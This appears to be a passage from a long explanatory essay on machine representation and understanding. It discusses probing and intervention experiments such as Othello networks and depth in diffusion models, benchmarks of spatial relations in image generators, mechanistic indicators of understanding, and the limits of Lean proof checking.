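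An experimenter could do the same with an image generator. They would take the internal state that supposedly places the cup above the book and copy it into a run whose prompt asks for the book on the cup. If the state does place the cup there, the new picture should show the cup on top and otherwise change little. Copying an unrelated state should not have this effect.

Successful probes do not guarantee successful interventions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both text and images. Probes that read all the activations scored at least 99.9% at every layer of both models. Changing the activations along a single direction had the predicted selective effect in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, changing them along a single direction or along 16 together did not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability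 Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general mistake as inferring control from decodability, which is an association.

A successful intervention makes it less plausible that people supply the connection to the world. The pixels change regardless of what the researcher calls the model's state. If "cup above book" were only her interpretation of some numbers, she would have no reason to expect that copying those numbers would raise the cup in the image.

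It still leaves some choice about how to describe the machine. We can describe the same circuit using B₁ and a different component, D, which is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. Since anyone who knows B₁ and D can work out B₂, both descriptions fit every ordinary run. The circuit checks two pairs in the original description, but one pair and the whole row in the new one. The descriptions also differ in which changes count as simple, because changing B₂ alone is a single step in the original and a more complicated operation in the new one. A physical circuit may have a separate part for B₂, which would favour the original description, but in a large network researchers often have to find the parts as well as name them.

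Changing the model's internal state also shows only how that state affects the picture. The experimenter checks whether people see the cup on top in the new picture, or whether a program trained on people's labels classifies it that way. Someone who thinks the state is about patterns of pixels that look like a cup can accept every such result. To decide whether it is about cups instead, we would need a theory of what makes a state about something, such as one based on why training preserved the state.

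### Othello networks

The best-known early experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3". The training data contained neither the rules nor any description of the board.

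Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the model's moves were legal. The researchers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, and 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. The model could not have taken these moves from a memorised list, because many of the positions were new to it.

The researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in one with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite color, and let the network continue. On average, its predictions contained 0.12 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

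These probes had an extra layer, because simpler, linear ones made errors on more than 20% of squares. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg traced those errors to the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so its record of a black disc changes when the turn passes. When they changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", linear probes were right about nearly every square. This is perhaps the best reply to the worry about labels, because although the researchers chose both sets, the network's own organisation made one work much better than the other.

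More recent work has narrowed the finding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave trained models small amounts of data from new tasks to see which similarities the models relied on when they generalised. Othello models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. The activations may therefore contain the whole board while the model relies mostly on the part its training rewarded. Harding's separate criterion of use calls for checking which of the information in the activations the model actually uses.

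Yetman also describes a 2022 experiment on colours by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one region of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours elsewhere. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples were scrambled. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every name was wrong but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%. It had evidently picked up the relations among the colours, but its success didn't depend on the names being attached to the right ones.

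### Depth in a diffusion model

Also in 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg's *Beyond Surface Statistics* looked for representations of scenes inside Stable Diffusion. The generator had learned from flat pictures and captions, without any measurements of distance. The researchers generated pictures and used other programs to mark the main object and estimate how far away each part of the scene was. Linear probes could read both properties from the generator's activations, even early in the denoising, when the unfinished picture still looks like little but noise to a person.

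The researchers then chose a new position for the main object and altered the activations until the probe reported the object there. They measured the result with the Dice score,

2 × (area common to both regions) / (sum of the two areas),

which is 1 if the object fills exactly the chosen region and 0 if it misses it entirely. The median score was 0.69 after the intervention and 0.46 without it. The change was in the predicted direction but far from complete.

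Depth is more interesting than redness because a flat picture has no depth. A state that separates near things from far ones seems to be about the scene and not just the pixels. Someone who prefers the pixel reading could reply that "near" summarises visible patterns, such as larger shapes, sharper edges and outlines that interrupt other outlines. The intervention doesn't settle this, and since nobody photographed the scene, there is no actual distance that the state could match.

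### Mere causal intermediaries

John Krakauer and William Ramsey object that experiments of this general kind don't show that anything represents anything. They are criticising neuroscience, particularly an approach exemplified by *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), in which Pohl, Walker and colleagues seek to replace the field's inconsistent terms with a common framework. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the objection, calling a brain state a causal mediator, a step between the input and the behaviour, explains and predicts just as much as calling it a representation. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence, such as evidence of how higher-level operations "consume" the state.

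The objection also applies to networks. Turning a gear in a clock moves the hands, but that doesn't show that the gear represents the time. Likewise, if someone changes an activation and the cup moves, that shows only that the activation is part of the process that places the cup. Ramsey has made this objection for years. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey accepted the structured representations of the computational theory of mind in his 2007 book, but compared other supposed representations to receptors and causal mediators.

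Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that scientists can reasonably use the word "representation" liberally because they don't yet know which properties will matter in explaining cognition. *Evaluating Neural Representations (2024)* adds that this use lets neuroscientists relate a cell in the visual cortex to an edge in the world and skip the many steps between them. These are good reasons to keep a convenient word, but Krakauer and Ramsey could accept them and still deny that the cell has content.

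Aizawa's *Evidence for Representation* gives a more direct defence of inferring representations from what they explain. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, because this would explain how they find their way through mazes. Scientists did not find cells that might form part of such a map until 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from brain cells whose firing depended on where a rat was.

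Yetman agrees with Ramsey that the word "representation" becomes empty if it covers every step between input and output, and he offers his conditions as a stricter standard. They may still be too loose for Krakauer and Ramsey, because the running sum in an oven controller seems to meet them. It carries usable information about the oven's past temperature and helps keep the temperature steady in varied circumstances.

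The Othello experiment comes closer to what they ask for, because it gives evidence about how the network consumes an internal state. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions for several moves changed at once to match the rules for the new board. The hypothesis that the state stands for a disc on that square predicts these changes in advance, even for boards that can't occur in a real game, because it specifies how later steps should combine that disc with the others. A causal mediator could have all the same effects, but describing the state only as a mediator would let us list them only after the experiment.

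In a similar test for a generator, researchers would move the cup and check what else changes. If its shadow also moves and the part of the book it had hidden comes into view, the later steps are using the state as the position of a solid object. If the shadow stays where it was, "causal intermediary" may be the better description of the state.

### Lists of objects and arrangements of objects

Companies don't release the internal numbers of many current image generators, so outsiders have to judge them by their pictures. The most informative prompts specify how objects are arranged, since a generator could draw a cup and a book without distinguishing a cup on a book from a book on a cup.

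Early systems did badly with descriptions of how things are related. The Winoground test (2022) has 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Models that match pictures with text did little better than guessing. In the same year, Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for pictures of simple relations, including who was doing what to whom, and people judged that only about 22% of the pictures matched the prompt.

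*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey first released in November 2025, traces such failures to negation, counting and spatial relations. Captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain, so image generators are trained on few examples of "no". A user who asks for a cup on a book "with no teaspoon" may get a teaspoon because she mentioned one. The survey reports that counting errors grow roughly as n^β, where n is the number of objects and β is between 1.2 and 1.5. Doubling the number of cups would then multiply the errors by 2.3 to 2.8.

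For spatial relations, Vatsa and colleagues draw a rectangle around each object. If the cup's rectangle has its top edge at height y_c and is h_c tall, and the book's top edge is at y_b (measuring downwards from the top of the picture), then the cup is on the book if

|y_c + h_c − y_b| < ε

and the two rectangles overlap horizontally. The formula says that the bottom of the cup is within a small distance ε of the top of the book. Suppose the cup's top is at 30 and its height is 25, so that its bottom is at 55. If the book's top edge is also at 55, the cup passes.

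But if the camera looks down at the book, the book's rectangle might begin at 40, and the cup would not count as "on" the book, although anyone could see that it is. A cup some distance behind the book could count if the edges lined up. Even this definition of "on" describes a pattern in the picture, and people must decide when that pattern corresponds to one thing resting on another.

Generators fail more often when a prompt combines several demands. If a generator satisfied a count, a spatial relation and a negation 70% of the time each, and the three were independent, it would satisfy all of them about 34% of the time (0.7³). Vatsa and colleagues report that real systems do worse than this because satisfying one demand interferes with satisfying another. They attribute this to the design of the networks, which compute with continuous quantities and have no explicit step for counting, and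 they conclude that scaling up current designs will not solve the problem.

More recent scores give some reason to doubt that conclusion. Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, tested generators on 200 prompts. A model that reads images answered checklist questions about the objects, attributes, numbers, positions and text in each result. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 met 68.8% of the requirements, and its successor, GPT-image-2, met 90.7%. On prompts for designs and diagrams, where exact layout matters most, the score rose from 58.1% to 94.4%.

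The test has no separate score for relations, so a generator could score high overall and still be somewhat weak at arranging objects. Passing 90.7% of requirements also doesn't mean getting 90.7% of pictures entirely right. At that rate, a generator would meet all of ten independent requirements only about 38% of the time. Still, the improvement is large, and current generators clearly do much more than collect the right objects.

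### Imagining a scene and drawing it in code

Language models can also work out what a scene would look like from words alone. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) adapted a psychological test in which people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The researchers wrote 48 new puzzles, so that models could not have seen the answers in training, and added 12 existing ones.

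The 100 human participants scored an average of 2.85 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. GPT-5's score fell to 2.04 when the researchers limited it to minimal written reasoning. Letting a model generate pictures along the way didn't help, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it did so.

McCarty and Morales suggest that the models may solve the puzzles with descriptions instead of mental pictures. People who report no visual imagery do almost as well as others on such tasks, and many say they use verbal strategies. The result is therefore good evidence that a system can combine shapes and relations correctly without a mental picture, but it doesn't identify which internal states produce the answers. A model could also recognise the umbrella from text about what letters look like, and its success would then depend on people's earlier descriptions.

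Zhou and colleagues studied agents that draw by writing programs. The main agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 85.8% of the checklist requirements with Canvas 2D, its highest-scoring drawing tool. It scored 83.0% when it could not see its drawing and 85.6% when it could, so it must have been able to place objects correctly from the code alone. But its pictures won at most 28% of comparisons with GPT-image-1 on whether a scene was physically plausible.

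The researchers also had the agent redraw 200 pictures as code before it knew what they would ask about them. In a fresh session, it answered 69% of the questions correctly from the code, 65% from the drawing the code produced and 74% from the original picture. In one case it correctly counted four buttons from the code but found only three in the photograph. The code preserved much of the information needed to answer the questions, in a form the agent could use. Like the chess program's grid, this code represents a scene explicitly, although its commands for circles and colours get their meaning from a language that people designed.

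In another test, the agent got a list of furniture, chose where to put each piece in a room, drew the room while turning to face different walls, and then drew a floor plan. Even when the researchers deleted its earlier drawings, 99% of the pieces were at the same wall in its views as in its plan, compared with 31% by chance. When each view came from a fresh session with no record of the agent's choices, only 24% matched.

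Zhou and colleagues take this as support for an internal representation of the scene that doesn't depend on any particular drawing tool. However, the agent kept a hidden record of its reasoning between drawings, so it may have relied on a written note of the arrangement, such as where the sofa was, instead of a lasting internal picture. Even with such a note, it would still have had to work out correctly what someone facing each wall would see.

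In one experiment, the researchers asked the agent for a picture of a red apple on a white table, one pixel at a time. In each of 16,384 separate sessions, the agent gave the colour of a single point without access to its other answers. Together, the answers formed a rough picture of the apple, so something in the model must link positions to parts of a typical apple picture. This could be a detailed scene, or little more than a rule that the middle is red and the edges are white. The researchers could not look inside the model to find out.

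### Whether generated videos obey physics

Video is a more demanding test, because an object has to behave consistently from one frame to the next. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as falling dominoes and liquids being poured, showed generators the beginning, and compared their continuations with what happened. They set the scale so that two real recordings of the same event would score 100%. The best generator scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

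*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), an earlier study by Bingyi Kang and colleagues, suggests one way such failures can arise. They trained video generators on simple simulations of moving shapes, where they knew the exact laws of motion. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes like those in training but often wrong outside that range. A generator trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square as it moved, because it matched the ball to the training examples that shared its colour rather than those that shared its shape.

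Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best generators can do now, but the methods are still useful. A generator that tracked the ball as an object with a colour, a shape and a speed should have kept its shape the same, whereas one that relied on which features usually occur together might have changed it. In a film of someone pulling the book out from under the cup, the same difference would show in whether the cup falls and whether it is still the same cup when it lands.

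## What follows for judging machine understanding

Suppose a generator makes a film in which someone pulls the book away, and the cup falls and is still the same cup when it lands. Some people would conclude that the generator understands the scene. Others would first want to look inside the generator, and a few would refuse to say that anything understands cups without having felt one. Chen and colleagues argue that people in such disputes often agree about the facts but differ over what understanding is. They therefore try to make precise each part of the question "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target.

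### Two predictors of falling objects

Chen and colleagues sort theories of understanding into two main families. Model-based theories define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of T depend on one another, while ability-based theories define it by what the system can do. Either kind of theory can also require a certain causal history, in which the system acquired its model or ability through some connection with T. Either can require experience as well.

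To compare these accounts, they imagine two programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2 seconds, this gives 19.6 metres. A real ball falls slightly less far because the air slows it down, so the measured figure in the table can be the better one. On a particular test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%.

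If understanding consists in that score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But people who judge systems by their abilities usually care about new cases too. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless someone measured a fall that lasted 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP's 83% depends heavily on which times the testers chose, and it would score zero on a test made up of times missing from its table. If an ability-based account of understanding counts generalisation, it favours EQUATION.

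A model-based account also favours EQUATION, but for a different reason. EQUATION works from a formula in which distance depends on the square of the time, so doubling the time quadruples the distance. The numbers in LOOK-UP's table may roughly fit the same pattern, but the program does not use that pattern. On this account, a test score is only indirect evidence about what is inside a system, and here it is misleading.

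If understanding requires the right kind of history, what each program could be said to understand depends partly on where its contents came from. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, they connect it to particular objects that fell through real air, but Chen and colleagues think it would be too generous to say that it understands gravity. They don't specify where EQUATION got its formula, but they take the formula's accuracy and form as good evidence that real measurements shaped it in some way, which might justify saying that EQUATION understands something broader than particular falls. Requiring experience doesn't distinguish the programs, since presumably neither has any.

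EQUATION does better on most of these accounts, but a spreadsheet with the formula in one cell would do just as well, and hardly anyone would say the spreadsheet understands gravity. The accounts provide a way to rank the two programs but no threshold for understanding. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree and start from the common idea that it involves seeing how things are connected. The formula connects only two quantities, while someone who understands falling also knows why the formula is badly wrong for a feather.

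### Which system is in question

People who ask whether "the AI" understands something often leave it unclear which system they mean. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, which apply to the image generator as follows:

| Level | What the system includes | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A general technique, apart from any particular product | Diffusion models in general |
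| Trained system | One model after training, with its numbers frozen | The generator that receives the prompt |
| Embedded system | A trained system with resources it can use while it runs | The generator with a tool that checks where the objects are in its drafts |
| Distributed system | Several parts judged as a single unit | The generator and its user together |

The verdict can differ for a generator alone, a generator with a checking tool, and a generator with a user. Suppose the generator alone puts the cup on the book in 70% of its pictures. With a tool that rejects bad drafts, it might do much better. If a user asks for four pictures and the errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.3⁴). The generator and the user together are then nearly always right about the arrangement, but only because the user can tell a good picture from a bad one,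 which doesn't show that the generator can.

The verdict also depends on which situation the output is meant to represent. The user may want a picture of what is on her desk, but the trained generator has no information about the desk. If it were given a photograph of the desk, it could get the colour of the cup right. Even without the photograph, the generator and the user together could get the colour right, because she can see the desk and reject any picture that doesn't match it.

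Claims about a base system need especially broad evidence. Vatsa and colleagues blamed the design of current networks for failures with counting and spatial relations, but they observed these failures in particular trained generators. One generator of the same design that handled such prompts well would refute their claim.

In 1980, Searle's critics said that the man in the Chinese room, the rulebook and the paper together formed a system that understood Chinese, even if the man alone did not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. The critics can reply that a second system would then be running in the man's head, and that his own ignorance doesn't settle what that system understands.

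The dispute over whether people connect the output to the world is partly about which system is being judged. Jin's claim that people supply the connection is true of the generator and its users taken together. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their case for the trained model, so they could be right too. The remaining dispute is over how much credit a trained model deserves for connections that people helped to create.

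Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a photograph "class 949". A user without the list of codes doesn't know what this means, so she can't be connecting the label to the world. The people who prepared the training data made that connection when they put pictures of strawberries in the class. Chen and colleagues say that people act as a "bridge to the world" through labels, captions and feedback. On an account that requires the right history, this human contribution is part of the trained system's history, so the labellers need not count as part of the system, just as a pupil's teachers are not part of the pupil.

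### Indicators inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what a model-based verdict on a language model would require. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites many descriptions or appearances of the same thing.
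- State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that amount to facts, and in some cases a record that the model updates, such as the Othello network's record of the board.
- Principled understanding requires a general procedure in place of a collection of memorised facts.

Their main example of the first kind is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have responded to these, so the researchers checked that the strongest activations occurred only for this bridge. They then amplified the feature, and the model began to mention the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. These three checks test whether the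 feature is sensitive to the bridge, specific to it, and a cause of what the model writes.

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that start again at 0 after 112. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles, so that adding them meant making one turn after another around a circle of 113 steps. For numbers a and b, it scored each possible answer c by

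cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

and combined the scores from circles with five different speeds k.

One circle is not enough to single out the right answer. For 55 + 71 at k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores almost the same, 0.998. At k = 20, 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. If we add the scores from both circles, 13 gets 2, 30 gets 1.58 and 14 gets 1.44, so the right answer clearly has the highest total. To test their explanation, the researchers measured how well the network could do from memory with this circuit switched off, and how well the circuit could do alone with everything else switched off.

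Large models are seldom this tidy. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92 and another finds that its last digit is 5, which together give 95. Beckmann and Queloz admit that language models may largely be "bags of heuristics", without the simplicity that philosophers associate with deep understanding. They answer that people need simple rules because they can't keep a thousand shortcuts in mind, whereas a network can. This explains why a network might manage without simple rules, but it may still fail on a case that none of its shortcuts fits. They also report doubts about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate overlapping features, because some of the features they find may be statistical artefacts.

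In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann revise the account to fit this untidiness. They call a set of features, connections and circuits "sound" if it would reliably give right answers when controlling the output, because of how it works and how closely it matches the structure of the task. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case activates such a set, the model applies it correctly, and the set controls the output. Several sets can do the same job, so a researcher can't infer from one idle set that the model is guessing, or from one crude shortcut that its whole method is crude.

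### Mistaking one's own reading for the machine's

A researcher who names a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge looks at the inputs that activate it and describes what they have in common. Other descriptions may fit equally well. Beckmann and Queloz warn that a probe trained to detect politicians may actually detect politics, or people. If so, an evaluator who reports that the model is thinking about politicians has attributed her own label to the model.

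Someone who has read the prompt for a picture may see a cup resting on a book even if the cup's base doesn't quite touch the cover. Habits formed with other people can also mislead evaluators. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it, but Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme. An evaluator who had seen only the explanation would have credited it with a skill it didn't show.

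To reduce this risk, testers can score whether an output shows the correct consequences of a situation instead of how convincing it looks. If someone whips a book 4 centimetres thick from under a cup, the cup should reach the table after √(2 × 0.04 / 9.8) seconds, or about 0.09 seconds. That is about two frames of a film at 24 frames per second. A program can measure the fall, and no one has to decide whether the generator understands cups.

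Testers can also vary the situation while keeping the surface features the same, as the Winoground test did by reordering the words in its captions. If the prompts ask for a red cup on a blue book and then for the reverse, an image generator that always puts the cup on top will get half the pictures right, but it will score zero if testers give credit only when both pictures are right. Graders who describe the pictures without seeing the prompts are less likely to read the intended arrangement into them.

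The opposite test changes a surface feature and keeps the situation the same. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative, but relied partly on the actors' names. When researchers replaced a name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the model's classification often flipped. Its high score had hidden this shortcut, which could fail when a popular actor appeared in a bad film.

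Finally, a machine can act on the output. A robot could use the generated picture as a plan for stacking a real cup and book. If the picture shows most of the cup's base hanging over the edge, a cup placed that way will fall, even if every viewer thought the picture looked fine. A failure may come from the robot rather than the picture. But people decide what counts as success before the test, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular answer.

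### When a computer checks a proof

A computer can check a mathematical answer more strictly than a robot can check a picture. Lean, created by Leonardo de Moura, is a computer language for writing theorems and proofs. A program called a kernel checks that each proof is valid, and a proof can pass without persuading any reader. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote one of those four and a proof that its checking rules are consistent.

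The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a proof is valid from the question of what the theorem says. It warns that Lean can't establish whether a proven statement is the one its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The post contains a Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, and it looks like Fermat's theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

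A mathematician who takes the natural numbers to start at 1 may take that line of code to state Fermat's theorem, but her reading doesn't change what the line means. In Cummins's terms, her target is Fermat's theorem, but the statement has a different content. That content is derived, because it depends on conventions that Lean's designers chose, but it doesn't depend on her.

According to Xena, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and a mathematician who knows Lean can usually do this easily. The comparison is much harder when the necessary definitions are missing from Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building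 blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author considered Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was correct.

The proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the formal statement. If one of the definitions had described the wrong group, the classification would probably have been false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But a proof is much weaker evidence that a statement covers everything it was meant to. For example, a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly covered only n = 3 would still be true and provable.

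Xena reports a real gap of this kind. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

People therefore still have a job to do, but a much smaller one than premise 4 of the general argument suggests. The post's author had a computer check the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without having to interpret them. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the top matches the theorem mathematicians care about, but any such match exists before the person checks for it.

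### Capability, reliability and consciousness

Suppose these tests convinced everyone that a generator represents a cup on a book. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that such a verdict supports fewer claims about a system's abilities than people often assume. In one example, two programs have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about the map, including questions nobody has asked before. Both then receive reports on a different network, stating whether a passage connects each of the 15 pairs of places. One program builds a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference.

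Wu therefore separates the ability to apply a representation from the abilities to acquire one from a description, acquire one from observations, and retain one for later use. A generator that represents cups on books may draw them correctly in new rooms, but that doesn't show it could learn an unfamiliar arrangement from a few examples or retain it until the next day. Even if it can't learn new arrangements, it can still apply the ones it already represents.

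Representation does not guarantee reliability either. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how strongly that understanding controls its behaviour. They discuss a model that other researchers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always made legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied streets that could not exist, so those researchers concluded that it was very far from having learned the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later recovered an accurate map from its activations. The model still made errors because it represented its own position on that map too weakly on journeys unlike those in its training, such as journeys twice as long. Conversely, LOOK-UP can be very reliable for the times in its table without representing how distance depends on time.

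Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding also requires consciousness, and that recent work takes the idea more seriously than earlier work did. For example, someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but understand it better, or in another way, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If the difference lies in the experience, a machine without experience could represent both sizes correctly and still lack that kind of understanding. Chen and colleagues think it more plausible that experience leads to understanding by helping people build the right internal model than that it is part of the understanding itself.

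If understanding requires experience, it would be hard to test for in a machine, because there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. The requirement is most plausible for understanding another person, since understanding someone's grief may involve knowing what grief feels like. It is harder to say what experience would add to knowing that a cup on a book will fall if someone pulls the book away.
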